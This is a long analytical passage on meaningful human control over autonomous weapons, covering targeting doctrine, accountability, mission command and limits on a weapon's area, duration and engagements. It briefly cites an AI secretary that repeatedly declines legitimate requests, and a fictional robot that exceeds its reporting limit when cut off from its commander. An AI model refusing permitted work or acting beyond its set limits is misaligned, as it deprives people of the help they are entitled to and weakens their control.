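An instruction to respond to moral reasons gives engineers little guidance. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties that a design team could work on. Their examples are automated cars and hiring software, but the properties also apply to the munition over the town.

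1. *An explicit moral domain.* Designers specify where the system can work and also where it ought to. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but ought not to. The munition may be able to recognise armour in every street, and its users might still rule out the streets around a hospital.
2. *Compatible representations.* The people and the machine need matching models of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in charge. If the crew believes that the munition avoids vehicles near civilians and its software has no model of civilians, they do not match.
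3. *Ability and authority in line with responsibility.* Nobody should bear more responsibility than their authority supports, or have more authority than they are able to use. A crew with the authority to recall the munition and no working radio link fails this test.
4. *Explicit links between machine actions and human decisions.* The people who make morally important decisions are aware of their responsibility at the time, and afterwards others can readily identify which decisions led to a given outcome.

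The third property amounts to an inequality, ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility. It is probably the most useful of the four because it helps identify designs in which a person is present mainly to take the blame. Responsibility remains when the link fails, because whoever launched the munition knowing of that risk had both ability and authority at the time.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with scenarios. Their work gives designers a checklist derived from the theory, but no evidence that systems built to it are under better control. They also acknowledge that the boundary of the moral domain will stay blurred because people disagree about values and cannot quantify them. They therefore argue that people must be able to decide when to depart from that domain.

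### Rival starting points

Tracking and tracing describe relations between a system and some people, but don't specify what any particular person must do during an attack. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini start with the person's role, deriving human obligations from the main arguments against autonomous weapons. The legal rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require a "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack. Holding someone responsible requires an "accountability attractor". Human dignity requires a "moral agency enactor", so that a moral agent makes the decision to take a life.

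A sentry gun that recognised surrender flawlessly and had a well-informed designer would satisfy both tracking and tracing. But if nobody made a decision about the person it killed, nobody would fill the third of these roles. Whether that matters depends on the dignity argument, which needs its own defence. The roles are otherwise easier to turn into rules than tracking is, because a rule can require a person to do something.

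The philosopher Jovana Davidovic's 2023 article *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* distinguishes the aims people have in wanting control, which include safety and precision, responsibility, and morality and dignity. These aims can conflict. Requiring a person to approve each shot from a gun that defends against incoming missiles might help investigators establish who was responsible, but make the gun too slow to protect anyone. Giving a person the power to stop the gun improves safety if there is time to use it. Separating the aims explains why participants in Geneva so often talked past each other, since a delegation concerned with accuracy and one concerned with responsibility use the same term for different aims, but it doesn't settle which aim should take priority.

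### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons always hit the right people. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) they first argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine cannot replicate it. Their second argument grants, for the sake of discussion, that a machine could match human choices perfectly. It runs roughly as follows:

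1. A killing is morally deficient in one respect if whoever decides on it does not act for the right reasons, even when the target is legitimate.
2. A machine cannot act for the right reasons.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, the machine makes the decision to kill.
4. Killings by autonomous weapons are therefore morally deficient in at least one respect.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who longs to kill members of an ethnic group, joins the army when his country has a just war against that group, and kills only lawful targets. Most people would find something wrong with sending him. But he acts for bad reasons, whereas a machine has no reasons, so a closer comparison is a soldier who feels nothing about killing and follows the rules exactly. Intuitions about this soldier are weaker, and someone might worry about him only because he could become dangerous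 later.

The second premise is plausible for a simple weapon but harder to establish for every possible machine. The argument depends most on the third. A bullet doesn't act for reasons either, and nobody objects to bullets on that ground, because the shooter's reasons are the ones that matter. If an autonomous weapon is a tool like the bullet, the commander's reasons should count in the same way. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument requires the weapon to be capable enough of making decisions to take the choice away from the commander, yet unable to have reasons for that choice.

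Their best reply is that the commander had no reasons concerning this particular target, because the commander sent the munition to find armoured vehicles and never considered the one it hit. But the same is true of an artillery officer who shells a wooded position without knowing who is in it. The argument seems strongest against weapons that search for individuals over a long period, where the commander's reasons are most general. Even then, it shows only that the weapon is deficient in one respect, which could be outweighed if the weapon killed far fewer civilians.

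Tracking asks for less. The weapon's behaviour must vary with human reasons, and the weapon needn't have any reasons of its own.

### Whose reasons should the system track?

The tracking condition refers to "human" reasons without specifying whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left this to the circumstances. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law in a deliberately unlawful attack, the weapon does what she wants and responds to the features she cares about. They conclude that it satisfies both conditions, so the attack is a crime under meaningful human control. On this view, the commander's control makes her culpable for an attack that remains unacceptable.

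*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp 2022) argues that writers on tracking have confused two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, such as the belief that it will rain. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, such as the rain itself. Someone who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp holds that a system must track normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind the account requires it. Manipulated people still act on their beliefs and desires, but they lack sensitivity to good reasons.

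If Veluwenkamp is right, the criminal commander's weapon seems to fail the tracking condition, because the civilians' lives were a normative reason that it did not respond to. This fits the hope that meaningful control will protect people, but it also makes "control" depend partly on whether the attack was right. The earlier reading has an advantage, since it is natural to say that the commander was fully in control and committed a crime.

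Veluwenkamp also identifies a problem with normative reasons. On many moral theories they are *agent-neutral*, meaning they are reasons for everybody. The fact that an attack will kill a child is a reason for the commander, the engineer and a stranger alike to prevent it. A weapon that responds to this fact is not tracking any particular person's reasons, so tracking cannot identify who is responsible.

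In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which is about software agents and not weapons, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) answer that a system should track the reasons that come with a role. Their example is an AI secretary that keeps declining requests from a professor's students. Each refusal is defensible by itself, but together they breach the professor's duty as a supervisor. The example extends easily to the military, because the duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack. As Baum and colleagues admit, their answer works only where somebody occupies such a role. A simpler solution is to use tracing to identify the responsible person and use tracking only to assess whether the weapon responds to the right considerations, since Veluwenkamp's problem arises only if tracking has to do both.

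### Could a fully autonomous weapon pass?

The tracking condition does not require a person at the time of the attack. A weapon could satisfy it on its own if it reliably recognised surrender, noticed arriving refugees and held back whenever its commander would have done so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this as a conceptual possibility, and they do not require the weapon to have any general capacity for moral understanding.

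Article 36 would reject such a weapon. Nash told delegates in 2014 that the group believes the law requires people to judge each attack. Moyes added that a program directing force at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles only carries out a process that the commander anticipated, so better engineering cannot make a machine the judge. This defence doesn't rely on any forecast about technology, but it requires a narrow reading of "attack" and is open to the American reply that the commander exercised judgement at launch.

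The word "verifiably" in the tracking condition is the more practical obstacle. Testers can check some of the situations a weapon might face, but the condition also covers a wide range they haven't tried. A weapon might well have the right dispositions before anyone could know that it did.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, argues that it is paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to control them. It defines control as direct human oversight of and intervention in a system's actions, and proposes replacing control with command. The paradox follows from that definition. On the tracking account, more autonomy can mean more control if the added capability makes the weapon respond better to its commander's reasons.

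### Is one informed person enough?

Tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the design or use of the system, and that person need only be "in the position to" understand it. On a literal reading, an engineer who knows the munition well and accepts responsibility for it could satisfy the condition for an attack on a town the engineer has never heard of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want more than this, since they insist elsewhere that commanders need a sound understanding of their weapons, but their definition doesn't require it.

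The fourth design property partly closes the gap. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require moral understanding at least from those who make morally important decisions about design, deployment or use, and acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original condition. Both the engineer and the commander who launches the munition would need this understanding.

Horowitz and Scharre take the opposite view. In a modern air strike, one person chooses the target, another approves it and a third releases the bomb. They see no need for any of the three to have the complete picture, and each answers for their own part. This matches how armies work, but unless training had corrected the commander's mistake, it permits the arrangement in the sentry gun case, where each person did their part and relied on others for the rest. Requiring one person to combine technical and moral understanding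 rules out that arrangement, but it may be impossible for a complicated weapon.

### Does control matter in itself?

In *Rethinking "Meaningful Human Control"* (2024), Linda Eggert questions whether human control deserves its central place in the debate. This challenge is serious for all these accounts, because people mostly value control for the results they expect from it, which are lawful attacks, someone to hold responsible, and respect for those under attack. Control doesn't guarantee lawful attacks, as the criminal commander shows. It may not be necessary for responsibility, since a person who releases a weapon that nobody can control is responsible for releasing it, like the officer who laid the mines. And if a machine one day made fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do, insisting on human control could lead to more civilian deaths.

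Defenders can reply that tracing is also meant to prevent such deaths, since blaming the officer afterwards does nothing for the farmer who was killed. Baum and colleagues similarly distinguish a responsibility gap from a "control gap", which is closed by building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable, whether or not anyone can be blamed. But this makes control valuable because it reduces risk, so it gives no reason to keep a human decision when a machine would be safer without one. Someone who wants to keep a human decision even then needs a reason that doesn't depend on outcomes, such as the right-reasons argument or an appeal to dignity. Both arguments are strongest when the target is a person and have little force when a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile.

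## Control through the chain of command and across a weapon's life

In a planned air strike, the person who releases the bomb often knows less about the target than the people who chose it. Some military researchers conclude that armed forces control their attacks as organisations, through decisions that many people make before anyone fires, and that the debate has been wrong to look for control in the person who fires. Some of those decisions date from the weapon's design.

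### A bomb released through cloud

Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher in Amsterdam who talked to more than fifty military practitioners about targeting, made this case in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog. The example is a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud, with bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation.

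Before take-off, the pilot receives a package describing the target compound, its coordinates, the points to hit and the recommended bombs. It also contains an estimate that the risk to civilians is low, provided the crew takes certain measures. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target. The pilot flies to the zone from which the bombs can reach the compound, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release them, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis. Because the estimated risk is low, the pilot may not need to ask for permission in flight.

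Ekelhof saw arguments on both sides about whether this pilot has meaningful human control. Pressing a switch at a computer's suggestion closely resembles the button-pressing that Article 36 did not count as control. But the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and has reason to trust the people who vetted it. Ekelhof thought it better to ask whether the military organisation ensures control over the critical decisions, and proposed the term "distributed control" for how militaries share them out.

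The example is a problem for any standard that considers only the person who fires. If the pilot fails the standard, so does a common kind of strike that doesn't involve autonomous weapons. If the pilot passes, a person can have control without seeing the target or assessing the attack's legality. The example gives weaker support for saying that the munition over the town is under human control, because somebody chose the compound, but nobody chose the particular armoured vehicle that the munition finds.

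### Decisions in NATO's targeting cycle

NATO forces plan strikes in a six-phase cycle. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) and *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) describe this cycle from successive versions of the alliance's doctrine. Before it starts, NATO's governments decide to intervene, set goals and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or ground forces. The last column below is an inference about how each phase applies to the munition over the town, since neither paper discusses that case.

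| Phase | What people decide | The munition over the town |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and guidance | The commander of the whole force turns political goals into military tasks and limits civilian harm | Enemy armour in the region is worth attacking |
| 2. Target development | Analysts propose targets, other staff check the intelligence and the law, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one | The commander approves a type of vehicle, because nobody knows yet which vehicles are there |
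| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm | They estimate harm for the town in general, not for any one street corner |
| 4. Decision and assignment | The commander gives final approval and assigns targets and weapons to units, with restrictions | A brigade gets the munition, with a limit of one hour |
| 5. Planning and execution | The unit repeats the earlier steps in more detail, and someone fires | The crew sets the search area and launches |
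| 6. Assessment | Staff judge whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful | Someone finds out what the munition hit |

The phases overlap, and the results of the last feed back into the first. Most of the work of selecting targets happens in phase 2. Analysts may need months to understand how an oil refinery fits into the enemy's system and which part to strike, since hitting the wrong point could start a large fire and endanger people nearby. By one estimate Ekelhof heard at the Pentagon, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. Someone who looks for human control only at the moment of firing therefore misses most of the decisions.

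Roorda goes further, arguing that attacks must comply with the law but that it doesn't matter whether compliance comes from the weapon's abilities or from the way people use it. A weapon that can't tell a civilian from a soldier may be lawful where there are no civilians. The crucial decision is the one made at the "point of no return", after which people can no longer influence the violent effects. For a sniper, this point is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that its users can redirect in flight, it comes some time after launch, and for a platform that searches for tanks on its own, it is the launch. Whoever takes that decision has to consider the situation, how the weapon will probably behave, what could change before it strikes, the accuracy of the intelligence, and the rules. Anyone who isn't convinced that the effects will stay within the rules should plan further or cancel.

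This account of responsibility is workable, but it demands more of the commander as the search grows longer and the area busier. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, object that control at the planning stage is little help with targets of opportunity, which nobody knew about when planning ended. Roorda's own distinction between two kinds of target explains why. Some targets are specific, such as a particular vehicle at a particular place. Others are only members of an approved category, and in ordinary operations staff gather more information on such a target and obtain approval before anyone attacks it, whereas the munition over the town attacks without this step.

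The cycle also works less well in an intense war. Ekelhof reports that NATO countries ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. After that, forces mostly react to targets as they appear. Units acting in self-defence don't go through the process at all. So the careful vetting behind the F-16 pilot's bomb is most available in limited wars with time to plan, but armies are likely to want autonomous weapons most in intense wars.

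### Decisions over a weapon's life

The targeting cycle takes the available weapons as given. Several governments also count decisions made long before any war as part of human control. Australia describes a "system of control" with nine stages, starting with a government's strategic priorities, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). The UK government told the Group of Governmental Experts in 2023 that it builds in accountability from the first concept to the decision to deploy.

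People make different decisions at each stage:

1. *Design.* Engineers choose the training data, the software and what the operator's screen will show. If their data contains few farm vehicles, the weapon may mistake a tractor for a tank.
2. *Testing.* Testers choose the conditions to try, and someone decides how many errors are acceptable.
3. *Legal review.* Additional Protocol I obliges its members to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In Britain, serving military lawyers do this, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022).
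4. *Training.* Commanders decide when a unit knows the weapon's limits well enough to use it.
5. *Deployment.* A commander decides whether to use the weapon in this operation, against what, where and for how long.
6. *Use.* Operators adjust the weapon's instructions, watch it and stop it if an attack is going wrong.
7. *Review.* Staff examine what happened and decide whether the weapon needs changes. If they alter it substantially, lawyers may have to review it again.

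Trabucco, a legal scholar, built a theory of control on a similar sequence in three law-journal articles, one each on developers, commanders and operators. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Just Security, 2025) summarises the theory. Trabucco regards human control as a series of judgements "embedded" throughout the weapon's life, and thinks the usual picture of an operator ready to override the weapon is misleading. Operators get tired, defer to the machine and may be too slow, so in some ways they have the least control of the three groups. Commanders need to know how the weapon is likely to fail, but they don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bomb.

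States should therefore specify who exercises judgement, when and where, instead of giving general assurances of human control. They also have good reason to involve lawyers at the design stage, when changing the weapon is still cheap. However, an engineer's influence on a weapon differs from a commander's control of an attack. An engineer who chooses the training data affects every strike the weapon makes but cannot know the circumstances of each one in advance, so judging proportionality remains the commander's job.

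### Can shared control leave nobody in control?

Suppose the munition over the town hits a tractor carrying a family. The engineer says the target profile passed its tests. The lawyer approved the weapon in general and never heard of this town. The commander relied on that approval and set a one-hour limit. The crew launched where the commander told them to. All four may be right about their own part, but nobody considered whether there would be tractors in the area.

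Amoroso and Tamburrini expect people accused after such an attack to defend themselves by pointing to their limited role, the weapon's complexity and its unpredictable behaviour in battle. International criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness in an individual, and a court can't meet that requirement by combining four people's small oversights.

In its *Letter to the UK government* (2020), the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed attention to the whole life of a weapon but feared that Britain's approach focused too much on research and development. The group wanted control over battlefield decisions, including duties to limit where and for how long a weapon operates and what it may target.

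Roorda would reply that one person always lets the attack pass the point of no return. In the tractor case, that person is whoever ordered the launch, and they can't use the lawyer's approval to escape responsibility. The reply is convincing but limited, as Ekelhof's pilot shows. The pilot is also the last person able to stop the attack, and knows the compound only through other people's work. That is acceptable because those people examined the compound. Whoever orders the search of the town can't rely on colleagues in this way, because nobody examined the tractor.

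Two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV and the CAVV, addressed the same worry about accountability. Their *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) expresses the optimistic view in a section headed "a shift in accountability instead of an accountability gap". *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) makes specific proposals for human control at each stage of decision-making, and describes this as a key difference from the earlier advice. Ekelhof also does not assume that responsibility will simply shift. Each link in the chain limits what the next can decide, so new technology could give superiors and developers more responsibility, or leave nobody accountable if armies introduce it carelessly.

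Dividing up the work of an attack seems harmless as long as, for each legal question the attack raises, someone can name the person who answered it. This is possible for every question in the compound case, but in the tractor case no one can name a person who answered the question of what the weapon was about to hit. The tracing condition may fail there, as it can with the sentry gun.

### Commanding machines as if they were soldiers

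Commanders also delegate decisions to soldiers, which suggests that they might delegate some to machines. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), by Adam Hepworth and colleagues, takes this approach and proposes replacing control with command. Its model is mission command, which has roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army and which NATO has adopted as its philosophy of command. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. In the paper's scheme, the machine is one of the subordinates. This has practical appeal because an enemy can jam the link that direct control depends on, and waiting for a person's approval takes time.

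Spelled out, the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Commanders do not control each shot that their soldiers fire.
2. Law and military practice accept this.
3. An autonomous weapon resembles a soldier in the respects that make it acceptable.
4. So delegating attacks to an autonomous weapon can be acceptable too.

The first premise is true. A lieutenant who orders a platoon to take a house doesn't aim the rifles, but the soldier who fires each shot still controls it. So although control need not lie with the commander, it doesn't follow that an attack needs no human to judge it, which is the point in dispute.

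The second premise is also true, on certain conditions. The law accepts delegation to trained people who can refuse an order and who will answer for what they do. The law of war binds soldiers personally. They must be ready to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, because obeying one is no defence to a war crime and courts can punish them for it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, set out in Article 28 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Commanders also vary how much they delegate. Roorda notes that they can impose stricter limits on a unit they don't trust to comply.

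Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Soldiers understand what an order is for, so a soldier sent to clear armour from a town for a convoy will probably see that the job has lost its point if the convoy turns back. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker assessed which principles of mission command could apply to machines. Of the six that Hepworth and colleagues take up, he judged that one (accepting risk) applied, one (mutual trust) did not, and four (shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative) applied only in part. *Meaningful Human Command* changes all four to "yes", though for understanding and initiative only in a functional or bounded sense. Even accepting risk is a doubtful case, because a machine can calculate a risk, but a commander who accepts one also agrees to answer for it.

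Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out in *Programmed to Obey* that the law of war permits force against lawful targets without requiring it, so a soldier may spare an enemy whom it would be legal to kill. They argue that autonomous weapons would systematically apply force to the full extent of the law, and they object to this even if the weapons follow the law better than people do. A commander could give the weapon a narrower target profile, but that would only spare categories of people chosen in advance, and nobody would be there to take pity on a particular person. The same discretion lets soldiers commit atrocities, so its value depends on how they use it. The objection hardly applies when the target is an unmanned radar.

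Nobody can punish a munition as they could a soldier. This difference is less decisive than it seems, because the threat of punishment exists partly to change behaviour, and engineers can change a weapon's behaviour directly. But the victims lose the person who would answer to them.

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit, but a machine can't commit a crime because it has no criminal intent. Commanders who deliberately use a weapon against civilians are guilty in their own right. The harder case is a commander who should have known that something would go wrong but didn't. That commander may be liable if soldiers commit war crimes, but if an autonomous munition kills the same people by mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to be held responsible for. Legal scholars have proposed a form of command liability for autonomous weapons to fill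 this gap.

Machines do better than soldiers in other respects. Engineers can confine a munition to an area and a time limit, and it has no anger or fear to make it exceed them. An army can test the same software on thousands of simulated surrenders, which nobody could do with a recruit. But identical munitions share their flaws, so a thousand of them will all make the same mistake, whereas the soldiers of a platoon make different ones.

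The third premise is therefore false as it stands, though an autonomous weapon might still be acceptable for reasons other than resembling a soldier. Roorda argues along these lines and warns against treating weapons as agents that make choices. For Roorda the munition is a tool, and whoever launches it has to be satisfied in advance about everything it may do. A commander can't leave any judgement to a tool, so an army that wants a munition to exercise judgement has to treat it as a subordinate, which needs the qualities that make delegation to soldiers acceptable, or some substitute for them.

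Hepworth and colleagues test their proposal on a fictional story about a robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, the only way round adds 7 percent, and the vehicle's message fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander later approves. Hepworth and colleagues call this disciplined initiative. Because the story is fictional, it illustrates the idea but doesn't show that a machine could do it. The vehicle is also on a rescue mission, whereas an armed machine that exceeded its limits because it couldn't reach its commander would probably conflict with the December 2025 draft's measure on mission parameters.

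## Limiting targets, time, area and number of attacks

A commander has to judge in advance everything a munition may do, and restricting the munition makes this easier. There are far fewer outcomes to consider if it searches six streets for an hour than if it searches a whole province for a day.

Limiting targets, time, area and number of attacks is probably the least disputed form of human control. The Group's drafts of July 2024, November 2024 and December 2025 all limited the types of targets and the duration and area of an operation. According to Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions, 76 states had backed negotiations on successive versions of the text by September 2026 (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

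### Three kinds of limit

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the available measures into three kinds. It was a joint study by the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

- *Limits on the weapon* restrict its types of target, the area and duration of its search, and its effects. They also include mechanisms that shut it down.
- *Limits on the environment* keep civilians and the weapon apart, for example through an exclusion zone.
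- *Human–machine interaction* lets people supervise the weapon after launch and intervene.

All three kinds of measures address users' uncertainty about exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, when and where. Boulanin and colleagues argue that the measures together must give users "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects. They tested combinations in fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that no single combination suits every case. Most cases need all three kinds, but one can partly make up for another. For instance, if the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, the crew can't count on supervising the weapon, so the weapon needs a narrower target profile and an automatic shutdown.

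They also take a position on when an attack begins, which Article 36 left open in 2013. They argue that it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the search area that fits the profile is in danger. The limits therefore define the attack that the commander has to judge. On a rival reading, an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target, by which time the commander may know nothing about what is happening.

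### What each limit does

A restriction on the *type of target* reduces the risk that the weapon strikes something civilian. The safest profiles describe objects that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, because these, unlike a bus that temporarily carries soldiers, rarely become civilian halfway through a search. The profile also has to be narrow. Article 36 pointed out in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* that fewer target types can mean fewer civilian vehicles that happen to resemble the intended ones. Users can add a no-strike list of schools and hospitals, though it won't include a clinic that opened last week. (Whether a profile may describe people at all is a separate dispute.)

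*Duration* matters because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. With a one-hour limit, the commander's assumptions about the district have to hold for only an hour. Engineers can build in the limit with a timer or a small fuel tank, or the crew can switch the weapon off remotely if they still have a communication link to it.

A larger *area* contains more objects that might match the target profile, and the commander usually knows less about each part of it. The simplest way to limit the area is to fix the weapon in place, as with a sentry gun. For a flying munition, where the boundary is drawn can matter as much as the size of the area, since a stretch of open road may have far fewer civilians than a market square next to it.

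A cap on the *number of engagements* limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake. Without a cap, a weapon with a flawed target profile can make the same mistake until somebody notices or the ammunition runs out. For a similar reason, Boulanin and colleagues expect users to know how many munitions a weapon can release in an attack, and of what type.

The kind of environment a weapon is used in can matter more than any of its settings. At sea and in the air, armed forces declare exclusion zones and warn off civilian traffic by radio. On land they can use barriers, signs and voice warnings. These measures reduce mistaken strikes and protect people who would otherwise be near a genuine target. They work badly in towns, where people may have nowhere else to go, and the commander still has legal duties towards anyone who stays.

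Finally, a *means of deactivation* deals with weapons that malfunction, stray or outlast their purpose. A weapon might stop, destroy itself or return to a set place once it crosses its boundary. Article 36 welcomed such mechanisms but warned states not to see them as a solution in themselves. Even a munition that reliably destroys itself after an hour can hit the wrong vehicle before then.

### An illustrative calculation

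A simple formula shows how some of these limits interact. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real weapon or place. Suppose a munition searches for tanks in a district with civilian traffic:

expected wrong triggers = (*D* + *R* × *T*) × *A* × *p*

Here *D* is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre at launch, *R* is the number that arrive per square kilometre per hour, *T* is the search time in hours, *A* is the search area in square kilometres, and *p* is the chance that the munition mistakes a given civilian vehicle for a tank. This example uses *D* = 2, *R* = 6 and *p* = 0.001, so the munition classifies 99.9 percent of civilian vehicles correctly.

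In a search of 4 square kilometres for 15 minutes, the munition encounters (2 + 6 × 0.25) × 4 = 14 civilian vehicles and is expected to make 0.014 errors, or about one in every 70 searches. In a search of 100 square kilometres for 10 hours, it encounters (2 + 6 × 10) × 100 = 6,200 vehicles and is expected to make 6.2 errors.

| Expected wrong triggers | 15 minutes | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sq km | 0.014 | 0.25 |
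| 100 sq km | 0.35 | 6.2 |

The weapon is equally accurate in all four cases, but the largest search produces over 400 times as many errors as the smallest. Suppose the enemy has two tanks in the district and the munition always recognises them. Fewer than 1 percent of the triggers are wrong in the small search, if the commander has put it in the right place, compared with about three quarters in the large one. A commander who knows roughly where the tanks are can use a small search, but one who doesn't will be tempted to use a large one, so errors are most likely when the commander has little information.

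The formula estimates how often a weapon with unlimited ammunition would fire at the wrong thing. A cap of two engagements limits the weapon to at most two wrong strikes, however large the search is, but it doesn't make the first mistake much less likely. If the errors are independent and no strikes on tanks use up the cap first, the chance of at least one wrong strike is still above 99 percent in the large search, compared with about 1.4 percent in the small one. A cap also has to cover the whole operation. Most loitering munitions can strike only once anyway, so a limit of one strike each does little to restrict the total number of strikes if the crew launches fifty of them.

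The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that errors are independent. A munition with a low average error rate might still mistake every tractor of one model for a tank. If 30 of those tractors were working in the same 4 square kilometres at harvest time, the formula would badly underestimate the danger. The strongest reason for a cap is that it limits the damage from a flaw nobody knew about.

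The formula also leaves out people near a real tank when the munition hits it. Better target recognition would not protect them, but limiting the area the munition may search might.

### A gun, a munition and a mine

Armed forces have used autonomous weapons under limits like these for decades. The table compares ship guns that fire at incoming missiles, anti-radar loitering munitions such as the Harpy, and sea mines.

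| Limit | Ship's close-in gun | Anti-radar munition | Sea mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Fast objects approaching the ship | Sources of radar signals | Whatever disturbs its sensors, such as a passing hull |
| Duration | As long as the crew leaves it on | Hours | Months or years |
| Area | A small zone around the ship | A wide search area | One spot, unless it drifts |
| Engagements | Many, until the ammunition runs out | One | One |
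| Environment | Mostly open sea | Wherever there are radars, including towns | Shipping routes, often with warnings |
| Deactivation | The crew switches it off | Flight ends with the fuel, but the warhead needs its own safeguard | Depends on the model |

None of the three is tightly limited in every respect. The gun has no strict limit on time or number of attacks, but it protects a small zone, fires at a distinctive kind of target, and has a crew on board. The munition covers a wide area but can strike only once. The sea mine is the hardest to defend on these criteria because it lasts a long time and has a crude trigger, so a fishing boat that crosses the minefield after the war may set it off.

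Hague Convention VIII of 1907 sets a strict time limit on an automatic weapon by forbidding unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. It also forbids anchored contact mines that stay live after they break loose, which works like a geographical boundary.

### Mines on land as a precedent

The CCW has its own rules of this kind for land mines in Amended Protocol II, which its members adopted in 1996. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must have a self-destruct mechanism, and no more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. They must also have a backup that disables them, typically when a battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

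An army may lay by hand anti-personnel mines that lack these mechanisms, but it must then mark and guard the area and keep civilians out with a fence or other means. The Protocol lets an army choose between a limit on the weapon and a limit on the environment, the kind of substitution that Boulanin and colleagues describe. An army is excused from the marking and guarding if enemy action forces it out of the area.

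Mines fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, as Article 36 noted, although the Group's July 2024 draft excluded them. The Protocol matters to the wider debate because it contains numbers. Diplomats agreed on a failure rate and a date, although they often say that situations vary too much for fixed thresholds.

The precedent is also discouraging. The time limits only restrict how long a mine stays dangerous, and during those weeks either a soldier or a farmer can set it off. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the environmental limits (warning signs, landmarks and fences) were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians. In 1997 many governments decided that limits weren't enough for a weapon with such a crude trigger, and adopted the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether.

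### When conditions change after launch

A limit that the commander sets before launch can't adapt to what happens afterwards. Suppose a column of 300 civilian vehicles drives into the area during the small search above. It adds 300 × 0.001 = 0.3 expected errors and raises the total from 0.014 to 0.314. A time limit makes it less likely that a column arrives during the search, but doesn't help once one has arrived.

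This objection shows that limits are insufficient in many places, but not that they are useless. Boulanin and colleagues largely accept it. They allow that a commander activating a weapon may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching the profile will be a lawful target, as with warships or incoming missiles. But they think limits on the weapon will rarely be enough alone, and that people need to supervise and be able to intervene in "all but the most static and predictable" settings. A munition flying to its search area may need less supervision than one that is armed and looking for targets.

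Experts at the workshop behind the study disagreed about whether better technology could make limits unnecessary. Some saw limits as a response to the present weaknesses of sensors and software, so a more capable weapon would need fewer. Others held that the law requires people to judge each attack in context, whatever the weapon can do. Both groups accepted all three kinds of measure for now. The formula supports the first group's view on mistaken identity, because a low enough *p* would make even a large search safe. But somebody would still have to weigh the harm to people near a genuine target, so it doesn't settle the question of proportionality.

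### Limits too wide to matter

The large search in the example has a boundary and a time limit, so a duty to set limits would permit it unless the duty specified numerical maximums. The Group's drafts specify none. An army could even set the time limit to however long the fuel lasts and call this a restriction.

One remedy is to start from the number of errors that the commander is prepared to accept, here called *E*, and work back to the area:

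*A* = *E* ÷ (*p* × (*D* + *R* × *T*))

If the accepted rate is, on average, one wrong trigger in 20 searches, a 15-minute search can cover about 14 square kilometres and a 10-hour search only 0.8. This turns a vague duty into a calculation, but someone has to choose the rate, and the law of proportionality does not specify one. A risk that is acceptable when the target is a missile launcher about to fire may be unacceptable when it is a parked lorry.

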